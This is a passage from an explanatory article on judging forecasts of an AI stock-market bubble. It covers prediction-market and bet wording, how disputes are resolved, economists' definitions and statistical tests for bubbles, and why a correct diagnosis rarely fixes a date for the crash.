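The rules also don't specify how to combine the seven companies. If each counts equally, Nvidia's 47.5% fall contributes about 7 percentage points, so the other six would have had to be down by about 15% on average on 20 November for the combined fall to reach 20%. Weighting the companies by market value would make Nvidia count for more. The companies may also have peaked on different days, in which case adding up their separate falls would give a larger figure than measuring the fall in their combined value.

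The second route is clearer about prices. In November, the Nasdaq 100 fell to more than 15% below its peak. By the end of the month it was about 14% below, but this route doesn't require the fall to last.

### How close Polymarket's contract came to paying out

Super Micro, a maker of AI servers, already met one of Polymarket's six conditions when the contract opened. Its shares had peaked at almost $119 in March 2024, adjusted for a later stock split, and were trading in the $30s in November 2025. The contract required three conditions, so on a literal reading only two more were needed. A trader who assumed that all three had to be new events would have misjudged it.

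On that reading, the condition still held in November 2026 unless Super Micro had climbed back above about $59. SOXX was very probably down more than 40% as well, so the contract then depended on Nvidia. Nvidia fell 14% on 20 November to close at about $125.60. The threshold was a close at or below $119.62, half its record close, which a fall of about 18% that day would have reached.

The threshold is slightly uncertain because Polymarket's rules specify a closing price for the fall but not for the high. *Nvidia-Aktie 43% unter Allzeithoch* (2026) gives Nvidia's all-time high as $243.37, a price from early October that was above any close. Half of that is about $121.70, so a close at $121 would have led to a dispute over which high to use.

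The contract's 90-day clause is harder to interpret. The three events must have "occurred within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe". There are at least three ways to read this:

- All three events must happen in the last 90 days before the deadline, from 2 October 2026. A bankruptcy of OpenAI in May would then not count, which seems an odd result for a contract about a burst "by" the end of the year.
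- Events up to 90 days after the deadline also count, which would extend the contract to 31 March 2027. This conflicts with the opening sentence of the rules, which requires the downturn "by the specified date".
- The three events must happen within 90 days of one another. This makes the most sense as a definition of a crash, but it isn't what the sentence literally means.

SOXX's probable fall on 20 November fits all three readings. A halving of Nvidia's share price before the end of December would fit them too. The readings would give different answers if Nvidia first closed below $119.62 in January, and holders of Yes contracts would then have a reason to argue for the second.

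Super Micro's shares first fell by half in 2024, which raises a different problem. If an "event" means the day of the fall, the event happened too early under every reading. If it means any day on which the price is at least 50% down, the event may have been happening continuously. According to a note on Polymarket's page in spring 2026, none of the conditions had yet been met, which fits the first definition. But the note also described the three triggers as "simultaneous", a word that does not appear in the rules, so the note is weak evidence of how Polymarket would decide.

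### Why the bet was never close

Most of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue came from data centers, so its data center revenue was far above the bet's $8.5 billion threshold. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, compared with a threshold of $1.6 billion. Ellen needed two of the three conditions to be met, and these two could not be, so Anthropic's revenue could not change the outcome.

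Share prices could plunge at the same time because they depend on expected earnings in all future years. In the earlier worked example, lower expected growth halved the value of a share without changing the next year's earnings. Investors in November were revising their expectations for later years, while Nvidia was still delivering chips that customers had already decided to buy. If those customers cut back, the effect on Nvidia's revenue will come only later.

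A commenter pointed out that even at the start, the bet's thresholds implied a fall of at least 50% in the AI companies' revenues. The thresholds were also fixed in dollars, so they became harder to reach as the industry grew. By November 2026 Nvidia's data center revenue would have had to fall by roughly 90%. A condition such as "half of the highest previous quarter" would have adjusted for growth, as a drawdown does.

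Ellen and Abramovitch had discussed other measures. Ellen wanted to use venture capital investment in AI, but Abramovitch wanted to avoid any measure that interest rates, tariffs or the wider market could drive, and worried that one large funding round at a company such as SpaceX could dominate the total. They also considered Anthropic's valuation, but Ellen thought its executives would resist selling shares at a lower price for as long as they could, like homeowners who won't sell in a downturn. They settled on revenue as a compromise, partly because Ellen had asked for long odds.

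Under the compromise, Ellen bet on an outcome he did not really expect. He thought a crash was likely by 2029, and that it would most plausibly hit investment while subscription revenue mostly held up. Such a crash could meet none of the three conditions. Losing the bet will therefore be weak evidence against his diagnosis, although it will count against anyone who predicted a collapse in revenue by 2026.

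The stakes show what each of them believed about the agreed event. If *p* is the probability of a crash, Ellen breaks even when

$$25{,}000\,p=5{,}000\,(1-p)$$

so *p* is 1/6, or about 17%. Ellen at first put his chance of winning at roughly a quarter, which made the bet worth an average gain of $2,500 to him. He later lowered it to about one in eight, which turned the gain into an average loss of $1,250, but he kept to the agreement. Abramovitch put the chance at about 4%, mostly for accidents such as fraud or turmoil at one of the companies, and so expected to gain $3,800 on average.

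### Whether the cause should matter

The Manifold market's second route depends on what journalists wrote, and their reports mixed several causes. An Associated Press report carried by Newsday on 4 December mentioned the scrutiny of Nvidia's chief executive, but also described deeper concerns about whether AI could produce enough profit to justify the investment. Although that comes close to describing a bubble, the report did not say that one had burst, and the Associated Press is not one of the market's four named outlets.

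A trader marked as a bot foresaw this difficulty in March 2026. It called the attribution rule the main argument against buying Yes, since a crash with geopolitical causes might not be described in terms of an AI bubble. But it thought any large fall would probably be described that way, because AI valuations were already so central to the news. By the autumn, "AI sell-off" had become a standard phrase, and whoever resolves the market must decide whether it is similar enough to "AI bubble burst".

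Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* sets a stricter test. At least three major financial outlets must use a phrase such as "AI bubble burst" or "AI crash" and attribute the downturn mainly to AI. A fall in share prices counts only if the shares of at least three leading AI companies stay 30% or more below an earlier peak for three months. A drop in venture funding for AI can count instead. A fall that began in October 2026 can't pass the price test before January 2027.

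The creator of the 35% market took the opposite approach and ignored causes, while admitting that another tariff shock could produce a Yes. This is the better choice for most forecasts. A judge can then use prices to decide whether the crash happened and examine the cause separately, as part of the forecaster's mechanism. If tariffs bring down AI shares, someone who predicted that lenders would lose patience gets credit for the event but not for the explanation.

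### Who decides, and what happens when rules are unclear

Polymarket leaves disputed results to a voting system called UMA, which Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains. People who own UMA's cryptocurrency stake some of it on an answer, and the losing side forfeits its stake to the winners. Voters therefore try to guess how others will vote. The obvious guess is the true answer, so the system usually works. On Kalshi, a rival site, a staff member decides. On Manifold, the market's creator normally decides. Ellen and Abramovitch have to agree on the result between themselves.

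Unclear wording causes trouble under any of these arrangements, and "burst" is at least as vague as "suit" or "invasion", two words that caused trouble on Polymarket. Traders there bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He then appeared in jackets that some news organizations called suits and others did not, and the voters changed sides several times before settling on No. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, but Polymarket's market on an invasion of Venezuela resolved as No because its rules defined an invasion as an offensive meant to establish control over territory.

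Naming a source doesn't remove the problem either. One market on whether Russia had captured a Ukrainian town relied on a research institute's maps. Shortly before the deadline, an unapproved edit to the maps showed the town as captured, and the market resolved as Yes although Russia had not captured it. Kalshi once used a newspaper's preliminary viewing figures for the Oscars, which the newspaper replaced with higher ones the next day. These cases are rare among the thousands of markets the sites resolve every month, and Astral Codex Ten attributed nearly all the disputes to honest ambiguity rather than a failure of the voting system.

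Published accounts can also be corrected later. *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (梁, 2026) reports that on 4 December Nvidia disclosed a material weakness in its financial controls, including that senior management had failed to set the right tone. No plausible correction would bring its revenue near $8.5 billion, but a bet with a threshold of $115 billion would have needed a rule about whether the first published figure or a later correction counts.

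ClearMarket's *AI bubble burst in 2026?*, a review of Polymarket's contract, gave the contract's rules a C for clarity. The contract relies on companies, exchanges and "a consensus of credible reporting", but has no rule for when they disagree. This hardly matters for closing prices, since exchanges publish one official figure. It would matter more if OpenAI sold most of its business and news organizations disagreed about whether that was an acquisition.

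### One bubble or several

The investment strategist Dhaval Joshi, until recently at the London firm BCA Research, described a "rolling sequence of bubbles" in August 2026 rather than a single AI bubble (Lichtenberg, 2026, *There isn't just one AI bubble, strategist says*). Joshi thinks investors keep guessing wrongly who will profit from AI, and each wrong guess inflates a different asset before they correct it.

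Software shares rose first, because investors expected AI to make software companies' products more useful, then fell when investors realized that AI agents threatened the subscriptions those companies sold. Silver nearly tripled in price because data centers need good electrical conductors, and fell when investors remembered that other metals conduct electricity too. Chip shares rose because investors believed chipmakers could charge almost anything. Joshi expected chipmakers' profit margins to "crash back to earth" once supply caught up with demand, and thought the chip boom was already unwinding.

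Prices in 2026 partly support this. The index behind SOXL peaked in June, while Nvidia only passed its May high on 5 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Breaks to $238.90, Setting a New 52-Week High* (2026). Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, was therefore setting new records about seven weeks after Joshi had described the chip boom as unwinding. Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026) reports that the PHLX index fell 6.4% on 4 December, a day after topping 10,000. Anthropic rose more than 4% to a record the same day, its seventh daily gain in a row, according to 梁. Whether a forecast of a crash in "AI shares" looked right that day depended on which shares were counted.

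To the objection that markets always work this way, with investors trying out an idea and correcting it when it proves wrong, Joshi replied that ordinary corrections are smaller and slower. Joshi called it a bubble if people can make a fortune within weeks or months and lose it just as quickly. Nobody can test this definition without numbers for the size and speed of the gains and losses. To spot the next bubble, Joshi mainly looked for anything that had risen very sharply, such as an almost obsolete memory chip whose price had gone up 600% in less than a year. Many assets would qualify, and some would fall for unrelated reasons.

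Joshi also thought that the sequence had so far prevented different AI investments from crashing together. He said a sharp rise in real interest rates or bond yields, a sharp cut in data center spending, or a serious recession could end it. The sell-off that began in October was broad enough to take the Nasdaq Composite down 18%, so it fits his theory less well than the separate falls in software and silver do. The rise of Anthropic and the many shares outside technology that held up on 4 December fit the theory better.

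The busts in software and silver would not have met any of the four definitions. That is reasonable for a contract about the AI industry as a whole, but a forecaster who thinks there are several bubbles should write a separate forecast for each, with its own assets and deadline. Otherwise the forecaster can wait to see which asset falls and claim to have meant that one. Someone who predicts a general collapse should require several kinds of AI company to fall within the same few months, which is roughly what Polymarket tried to do with its list.

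### A short test for good criteria

Before publishing a forecast, its author can put these questions to a colleague who disagrees about AI:

1. Which prices or figures count, from what starting point, and does the fall have to last?
2. Is any of the conditions already true today?
3. If the bubble burst exactly as the forecaster expects, would the answer be Yes? Ellen's bet fails here.
4. Would the rule have given a sensible answer during the tariff sell-off of April 2025? The RAND question fails here.
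5. Who decides, and which figure counts if sources disagree or a company corrects its accounts?

The analyst in the earlier example, who expects AI shares to halve before the end of 2027, could restate the forecast as: "For 60 trading days in a row, starting before 1 January 2028, the PHLX Semiconductor index will close at least 50% below its highest previous close. The forecast will be judged on Nasdaq's published closing levels, whatever the cause of the fall." A critic may object that chip companies are a poor stand-in for AI, but can settle that with the analyst before prices move. If the 60 days began on the last trading day of 2027, the result would be known around the end of March 2028.

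## Testing the diagnosis without the date

Closing prices can show whether AI shares halved, but not whether they were overpriced beforehand, which depends on earnings that companies will report over decades. The diagnosis can still be right or wrong regardless of the date, and a judge can gather evidence about it before any burst. The relevant evidence depends on what the forecaster means by a bubble.

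### Fama and Shiller

Eugene Fama and Robert Shiller shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2013, but they disagreed about bubbles. Fama is the best-known defender of the view that prices reflect available information. That year he said on NPR's *Planet Money* that the word bubble "drives me nuts" and challenged other economists to predict the next one, as Briefly's *Are we in an AI bubble?* recounts.

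In his Nobel lecture, Fama defined a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable steep fall. Under that definition, anyone who calls a bubble is forecasting a fall. If investors could tell that a $200 share was about to drop to $100, they would sell it now, and the price would drop today. Anyone who calls a bubble therefore claims to know something that prices don't yet reflect. To support that claim, they must predict falls correctly more often than they would by chance. One crash after such a call is not enough evidence, because some price rises end in a crash anyway.

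Shiller describes a bubble as a kind of social contagion. Rising prices attract buyers, who tell stories about why prices will keep rising, and the stories attract more buyers. Nobody can calculate when the enthusiasm will run out. Skeptics can't easily correct the price by short selling, because they may run out of money before it falls. So a share can be overpriced today even if nobody can say when its price will fall.

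The two views are easier to compare over ten years than over one. In the earlier example, a share trades at $200 although its earnings justify only $100. Suppose earnings grow by 3% a year, as the pessimist expects, and the price gradually returns to its earnings-based value over ten years without ever crashing. Someone who buys at $200 collects about $57 in dividends, sells at that value, which is by then $134, and loses about half a percent a year. If the optimist is right and earnings grow by 5.5% a year, the same buyer gains 8% a year.

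The diagnosis therefore predicts poor returns even if the bubble never bursts, and a judge can check that without a date for the collapse. But the check is slow and noisy, because yearly returns on a broad share index often differ from their average by 15 to 20 percentage points. Averaging over ten years cuts the typical difference to about 5 or 6 points, so a gap of 8.5 points would be persuasive but not conclusive.

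Other economists' definitions lie between these two. Chen, Bredin and Potì (2023) give the usual one, a price far above the value anyone can justify. Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, uses a stricter test in the college's *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*. Smith thinks most AI shares cost far more than any plausible assumption about income could support. To apply that test to the $200 share, he would have to show that 5.5% growth is implausible, which is harder than showing that 3% is more likely. Robin Greenwood of Harvard Business School defines a bubble as a market in which investors get carried away, but adds that investors often get excited for good reason.

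### Comparing prices with later earnings

The most direct test is to wait and see what companies earn. In 1981 Shiller did this for about a century of American share prices. For each year *t*, he calculated what the shares would have been worth to someone who already knew every later dividend *D*:

$$P^*_t=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{D_{t+k}}{(1+r)^k}$$

If investors are rational, the actual price is their best forecast of this value. A good forecast varies less than the thing it predicts, because it leaves out the surprises. Shiller found instead that prices had varied five to thirteen times as much as news about dividends could explain.

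Fama and others replied that *r* is not constant. Investors demand higher returns in frightening times and lower ones in calm times, so prices can swing even when expected dividends do not. The same argument can be made for AI shares. Caixin Global's *Why AI Stocks Are Defying Gravity and What Could Bring Them Down* (2025) notes that falling interest rates are one way to rationalize high valuations.

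A fair price can also look like a bubble in hindsight. Suppose a share has a 25% chance of being worth $500, because the company comes to dominate a huge industry, and a 75% chance of being worth $100. A fair price is 0.25 × 500 + 0.75 × 100, or $200. Three times out of four, the share will turn out to be worth half what buyers paid, even though nobody made a mistake. Part of the case for high AI share prices similarly rests on a small chance of enormous profits. Because there is only one AI boom, a judge can't observe the many such bets needed to tell bad luck from overpricing.

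Investors who don't want to wait use past earnings instead. Shiller's best-known ratio divides the price by average earnings over the previous ten years, adjusted for inflation. According to The Spectator Australia, it stood at 41.20 for American shares at the end of October 2025, against an average of 17.29 since 1881 and a dot-com peak of 44.19 in 1999. But on 4 December 2026, even after the sell-off, the S&P 500 was still almost 7% above its end-of-October 2025 level of about 6,840. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* explains that high valuations predict low returns fairly well over many years but are useless over short periods.

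The ratio also works badly for companies that grow as fast as Nvidia. If earnings double every year, their ten-year average is a fifth of the latest year's figure, so a share priced at 30 times current earnings has a ratio of 150. If earnings grew 3% a year, the same share would have a ratio of 34.

### Looking for explosive prices

The economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed a test that needs no estimate of future earnings. It relies on how an overpriced share must behave if its owners are rational. Write the price as the earnings-based value plus an excess *B*. Owners who demand a return of *r* will hold the share only if they expect the excess to grow at that rate too:

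$$E_t[B_{t+1}]=(1+r)B_t$$

An excess that compounds like this eventually outgrows everything else in the price. The test looks for that pattern, usually in the ratio of price to dividends or in the logarithm of the price. With *y* standing for that series, an economist takes these steps:

1. Choose a start and an end month, and estimate how each month's change depends on the level the month before:

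$$\Delta y_t=\alpha+\beta y_{t-1}+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\psi_i\,\Delta y_{t-i}+\varepsilon_t$$

2. Look at *β*. If it is zero, *y* wanders at random. If it is negative, *y* tends to return to normal. If it is positive, growth feeds on itself. With *β* = 0.02 and *α* = 0, and ignoring the terms for recent changes, a ratio of 20 tends to rise by 0.4 the next month and a ratio of 40 by 0.8.
3. Divide the estimate of *β* by its standard error, to see how far it is from zero compared with its uncertainty.
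4. Keep the end month, repeat the calculation for every earlier start month that leaves enough data, and take the largest result. Using a single start month could hide a new bubble behind an old crash.
5. Simulate many series that wander at random, and find the threshold that they exceed only 5% of the time.
6. Move the end month forward. The bubble starts when the result first exceeds the threshold and ends when it drops below it again.

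In *Speculative Bubbles in the Recent AI Boom*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) later tested the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies. From December 2022 to January 2025, they found bubbles in the market and in every company except Apple. Much of the behavior they measured was only near-explosive, close to the boundary with a random walk. Their follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2026), again reported clear signs of exuberance in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia.

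The economists had already found a bubble in a period ending in January 2025, at the end of which Nvidia's shares stood at about $120. The shares fell by nearly half in the 2026 sell-off, but their lowest close, about $125.60, was still higher than that. Either the price has further to fall, or Nvidia's earnings have since grown enough to justify it, in which case the earlier price was not too high.

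The test's main weakness is that prices can explode because earnings do, and Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to autumn 2026. Economists can subtract the part of the price that measurable technological progress can explain and test only the remainder. The test then detects no speculation in the AI rally of 2020 to 2025, but still detects a speculative peak between December 1999 and March 2000. But this result depends on which measures of progress they subtract, so they must again argue about what the shares are worth. The test can also miss a share that is far too expensive if its price has stopped accelerating.

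### Checklists from earlier booms

Another approach is to ask whether a boom resembles those that ended badly. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland studied 58 innovations. Aviation, transistors and broadcast radio produced bubbles, but lasers, freon and FM radio became large businesses without one. Goldfarb and Kirsch rate each innovation from 0 to 8 on four factors:

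- uncertainty about how the technology will develop and make money
- "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend on that technology alone
- novice investors who can buy in
- a compelling story that coordinates investors' beliefs

In late 2025 Goldfarb gave AI the maximum score of 8. He considers its closest precedents to include aviation and radio, which helped inflate the bubble that burst in 1929. But the score is not a probability, and none of the four factors measures price. AI could still score 8 after its shares had fallen by 80%, although they might then be cheap. Goldfarb and Kirsch also knew how each historical boom had ended when they rated it, and it's easier to see a misleading story in radio shares after 1929 than before.

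Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, does include prices in his list of four signs: overvaluation, bubble beliefs among investors, inflows of new money, and companies issuing shares. In January 2026 he thought share issuance was missing and said there was no AI bubble. By November he saw all four signs and put the chance of a bubble at 70%, according to *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

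Lamont counted $2.4 trillion of net share issuance in the year to 12 November. SpaceX accounted for $2.2 trillion of that, because his method counts a newly listed company at its full market value. Without SpaceX, the total is $192 billion, which is still a reversal from the year before, when companies bought back a net $69 billion of their own shares. But executives may issue shares because they think the price is too high, or because they need money for data centers. Lamont said he wasn't sure which it was and that it could be both.

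Lamont said a successful Anthropic IPO would make him more confident there was a bubble. Ed Zitron predicted a burst in which AI companies would be unable to go public, so a successful IPO counts against his forecast. The two positions are compatible, because easy share sales are a sign of a bubble and failed ones are a sign that it is ending.

### What 170 years of The Economist add

Economists at London Business School and Cambridge, including Marco Grotteria, used large language models to analyse about 796,000 articles that The Economist published between 1843 and 2013. The models picked out some 468,000 with a substantive discussion of financial markets and scored each on several measures, such as the presence of particular financial indicators and the intensity of speculative stories (Wilkins, *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, 2026). According to 中财网's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97%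 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, the researchers also looked for language about valuation worries, regulators' warnings and investor mania.

The economists compared the scores with 22 known bubbles in ten countries, from the railway mania of the 1840s to the housing boom before 2008. They then combined the scores in three statistical models and extended the index to September 2026. The highest estimate, a 97% probability of an AI bubble, came from a dynamic factor model, which treats many scores as imprecise measures of a few underlying trends. The other two models gave about 40%, still far above the historical average, according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026).

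Most headlines used only the 97%. A fair summary is "between 40% and 97%, depending on the model", which ranges from probably not to almost certainly. The 97% also demands a lot of the evidence. Suppose bubbles are present in a fifth of all months, and a signal appears in 74% of those. For the signal to imply a 97% chance of a bubble, it could appear in at most about 0.6% of ordinary months:

$$\frac{0.2\times0.74}{0.2\times0.74+0.8\times0.006}\approx0.97$$

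The 74% in this example is the study's own accuracy figure, but news reports differ on what it measures. 中财网 describes it as the share of bubble periods that the index identified. Techkoll refers to 74% of comparisons, which suggests that the index was higher in a bubble period than in an ordinary one 74% of the time. Guessing would score 50% on that measure, so 74% would be a much weaker result.

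The economists also found that journalists warn too often, which they call crying wolf. On average, the coverage implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed only 5.7% of the time, so the implied risk was about three and a half times too high. A rise above the usual level was informative. According to *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), a report by 俄罗斯卫星通讯社, the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik, a crash followed whenever the index passed 40% to 50%. The study had only 22 bubbles to learn from, so that can't have happened very often.

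This finding bears on an older argument about whether bubble talk is reassuring. Cathie Wood, the head of the investment firm ARK, was reassured that so many people were worried about AI. The Evidence-Based Investor agrees, citing an analysis of more than 5,000 crashes, and argues that prices collapse when almost nobody is worried. Lamont, in *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles*, replies that centuries of financial history suggest the opposite. Grotteria's result partly supports both sides, since most warnings come to nothing but unusually loud ones deserve attention.

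There are two reasons to discount the index somewhat. First, historians tend to remember a boom as a bubble because it crashed, so an index fitted to known bubbles may partly measure resemblance to booms that crashed. Second, the language models' training data covers what followed 1999 but not what followed September 2026, so information about the dot-com crash could influence how they score an article from 1999. *Speculation in the UK, 1785-2019* (Quinn, Turner and Walker, 2025) builds a similar index from reports in The Times, which would be a useful comparison if someone extended it to the AI boom.

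The 97% is also an estimate of the chance that a bubble existed, and it includes no date for a crash. London Business School publicized the study in an article by Grotteria and Othen (2026) whose title, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, goes well beyond that estimate. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) points out that none of the figures measures the chance of an imminent crash. On 10 October, Polymarket's traders gave a 6% chance that the bubble would burst by the end of the year (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year*, 2026), which is consistent with the 97% estimate.

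### What a crash would prove

Shares can crash even if they were fairly priced. In August 2026, economists at the European Central Bank argued that AI shares could suffer a severe correction whether their valuations were rational or speculative (Wealth Professional, *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?*, 2026).

Rising interest rates can make a share price fall sharply even when there is no bubble. Suppose the optimist is right about 5.5% growth, so the $200 share is fairly priced when investors demand 8%. If they start to demand 9%, its value falls 29% to 5/(0.09 − 0.055), or $143, without any bad news about the company. For comparison, Lamont said real long-term interest rates rose by about one percentage point in 2026. The investor Ray Dalio warned in early October that rising rates could burst the AI bubble, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ray Dalio warns the AI bubble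 is close to bursting* (2026). If rising rates did cause a fall, Dalio would be right about the trigger, but the fall alone wouldn't show that he was right about the bubble.

Every cause journalists gave for the 2026 sell-off could have lowered the price of a fairly valued share, but some are also evidence that investors had expected too much.

| Reported cause | What it adds to the diagnosis |
|---|---|
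| Doubts about AI profits, and OpenAI's missed target | Some support, since earlier growth expectations now look too high |
| Tighter credit and negative cash flow | Some support, if chip sales depended on funding that could not last |
| The inquiry into Nvidia's chief executive, and its late accounts | None, unless Nvidia restates its earnings |
| Export controls, data center moratoriums and AI regulation | Little, unless investors had ignored a risk they knew about |
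| Higher interest rates | Little, since they push down most shares |

Nvidia's shares recovered about a third of their total fall on 23 November, the day the company announced Jensen Huang's return, which gives a rough idea of the Huang affair's effect on the price. Part of the rebound may have been a general recovery, and the price later dropped again. Still, a judge who attributes the whole 47.5% fall to overpricing is probably counting some of that effect as evidence about AI profits.

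The absence of a crash is also weak evidence. Dalio and the fund manager Peter Lynch warned about the dot-com boom in 1995, and *How to spot a bubble bursting*, an article from The Economist, counts them as eventually right. The Nasdaq index it cites rose by nearly 1,100% from 1995 to March 2000 and then lost more than 80%. Five years without a crash did not show that prices were reasonable in 1999.

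But by those same figures, the index was still roughly twice its 1995 level at the bottom. If the warnings were about 1995 prices, the crash didn't confirm them, because people who bought then and held on were still ahead. A diagnosis applies to the prices on the day the forecaster makes it. Someone who called AI shares a bubble in 2023 needs to show that 2023 prices were too high, and a fall from the much higher prices of October 2026 doesn't show that.

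### Right about prices, wrong about the reasons

Forecasters can also be right that shares cost too much but wrong about why. EconoFact, an economics website, distinguishes two ways a boom can end. The technology can disappoint or be replaced by something better, or companies can fail to turn real economic gains into profits. Shareholders lose money either way, but a forecaster who predicted the first kind of ending should get no credit for the diagnosis if the second happens.

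Many skeptics argued that AI would earn little. *Is the AI industry in a bubble* quotes Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs, who in mid-2024 saw "low odds on AI-related revenue expansion" because he doubted that the technology could make employees smarter. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $3 billion at the time and about $50 billion in November 2026. That growth refutes the claim that AI companies would find few paying customers. Covello's claim is harder to judge, because his example was Salesforce, which spent heavily on AI and saw little benefit in its own sales. OpenAI's growth shows that customers will pay for AI, but it is only indirect evidence that AI raises those customers' revenue.

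Revenue doesn't settle the value of the shares either. If a company keeps a fraction *m* of next year's revenue *R* as profit, the earlier formula becomes

$$V=\frac{mR}{r-g}$$

With revenue of $100 billion and a gap of 4 percentage points between *r* and *g*, a company is worth $750 billion if it keeps 30% of its revenue and $125 billion if it keeps 5%. So AI could be very useful, and sell as well as its supporters hope, while the shares of the companies that make it lose most of their value.

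To find out whether a forecaster understood the boom, a judge can ask what each reason predicts apart from a fall in share prices:

- If AI earns little, sales should stagnate. They grew rapidly until autumn 2026, although OpenAI's then stayed flat for two months.
- If competition destroys profits, as Gary Marcus argued, margins should shrink even while sales grow. The companies' accounts over the next few years will test this.
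- If chipmakers prop up their own customers, Nvidia should eventually have to write off investments or pay out on its guarantees.
- If companies have overstated their earnings, they should have to restate them. On 6 December Nvidia still maintained that its earlier accounts contained no misstatement.

### Wildeford's case against a bubble

The forecaster Peter Wildeford made the opposite case in late 2025 in *AI is probably not a bubble*. He admitted he didn't know whether AI was a bubble, but thought the underlying bet looked fairly solid. OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown from $200 million in March 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025. Dot-com failures such as Pets.com had lost money on every sale, whereas AI companies had reasonable economics apart from their huge investments in infrastructure.

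Wildeford thought the better comparison was Britain's railways in the 1840s or the fiber-optic cables of the late 1990s, when rivals built far more than customers could use. But AI data centers were filling up as soon as they opened, and their chips could do other work if demand for AI fell short. He compared Nvidia's financing of its customers to a carmaker's loans to car buyers, which are sound as long as the buyers repay. Finally, AI might one day automate the whole economy, a payoff that was never possible for a railway company.

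Some of these arguments have held up better than others. OpenAI's revenue kept roughly tripling each year, rising from $13 billion to about $50 billion in 15 months. Wildeford had called its plan to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion in three years unprecedented, since no American company had done it in under seven. Demand for Nvidia's chips also stayed strong. But Wildeford had argued that Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon could pay for their data centers from existing cash flows without taking on debt. By the third quarter of 2026, cash flow had turned negative at three of the four, and Meta planned to raise nearly $98 billion by issuing shares.

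The argument from full automation has the same structure as the example of the share with a 25% chance of being worth $500. It can justify a high price, but without a probability and a payoff it could justify any price. A reader of Wildeford's post also objected that shares get their value from profits, and that AI companies may not keep any. The reader noted that the coding tool Cursor can switch between Claude, GPT and Gemini at will, which leaves their makers little power to raise prices.

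Wildeford also gave a forecast that can be scored, a roughly 30% chance of an AI-driven correction within three years, with AI-heavy shares falling by more than 20%. By late November 2026 Nvidia had fallen 47.5% and chip shares about 43%, so the correction happened in little more than a year, unless a judge attributes the fall mainly to other causes. That counts only mildly against him, since events with a 30% chance happen often. It counts even less against his view that AI was probably not a bubble. Nvidia had already dropped 37% by April 2025 and then climbed to new records, so a 20% fall is weak evidence about whether AI shares are overpriced.

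## Why a correct diagnosis rarely gives the date

A judge who accepts the pessimist's case that the $200 share is worth only $100 still can't tell when the price will fall. Economists have worked out several reasons why a share can stay overpriced for years even when the best-informed investors know it is.

### A known risk with an unknown date

Even a forecaster who knew the exact risk of a burst would struggle to name a date. The hazard rate is the chance that a bubble bursts in the next period, given that it has not burst yet. If it is *h* a month and never changes, the chance that the bubble has burst by the end of month *n* is

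$$P(T\le n)=1-(1-h)^n$$

With a hazard rate of 3% a month, the chance that the bubble has burst reaches 10% after about 3.5 months, 50% after 23 months and 90% after 76 months. Someone who knew on 6 December 2026 that AI shares were in such a bubble could say, with 80% confidence, only that it would burst between the spring of 2027 and the spring of 2033.

Naming a single month is harder still. The next month is always the most likely one, because the bubble can burst in a later month only if it survives until then. Yet the chance of a burst next month is only 3%, and the chance within three months is about 9%. For a burst within three months to be more likely than not, the hazard rate would have to be about 21% a month, seven times as high.

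A bubble with a constant hazard rate is never overdue. At 3% a month, the median wait is still 23 months after two years without a burst. In practice, nobody knows the rate. Suppose a forecaster considers 1% and 5% a month equally likely, which averages 3%. The middle 80% of outcomes then runs from 3.5 to 160 months. If the bubble survives for a year, the forecaster should lower the average to about 2.5%, because a bubble with a 1% rate is more likely to last that long. The hazard rate could also rise over time, for instance as companies take on debt, but a forecaster who thinks so needs better evidence than the bubble's age.

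### A bubble that pays investors to stay

In 1982 the economists Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson showed that rational investors can hold a share even though they know its price will collapse. In each period, the excess of the price over the earnings-based value survives with probability *p* and otherwise vanishes. With *r* as the return that investors demand per period, they will stay only if a surviving excess *B* grows fast enough to make up for the risk:

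$$B_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1+r}{p}\,B_t & \text{with probability } p\\[6pt] 0 & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}$$

The average of the two outcomes is (1 + *r*)*B*, the same growth that the test for explosive prices assumes.

If the bubble in the $200 share, with its $100 excess, has a 97% chance of surviving each month, investors who demand 8% a year need the excess to grow by about 3.8% in each month the bubble survives. If the bubble lasts a year, the excess will reach $156 and the earnings-based value $103, so the share will cost $259. A skeptic who sold at $200 will have missed a $59 gain, even though the diagnosis was right.

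The price doesn't help predict the collapse in this version of the model, because the risk is the same every month. According to a Reserve Bank of Australia survey, *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, Blanchard and Watson suggested that the bubble's chance of surviving could also depend on its age, its size or economic news. A forecaster who could measure that dependence would know when the risk was high. But investors in the model can be certain that the bubble will collapse without knowing when.

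### Running out of money first

Investors who think a share is overpriced can sell it short, and enough short selling would bring the price down. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, explained why this can fail. Professional investors usually trade with other people's money, and their clients can see a loss much more easily than judge the reasoning behind a trade.

Even a riskless bet can go wrong this way. Suppose two identical contracts for German bonds sell for 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys the first and sells the second is certain to profit when the contracts expire. But if the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000 before then, the exchange there will demand 5,000 marks immediately. A trader who can't pay has to close the position at a loss.

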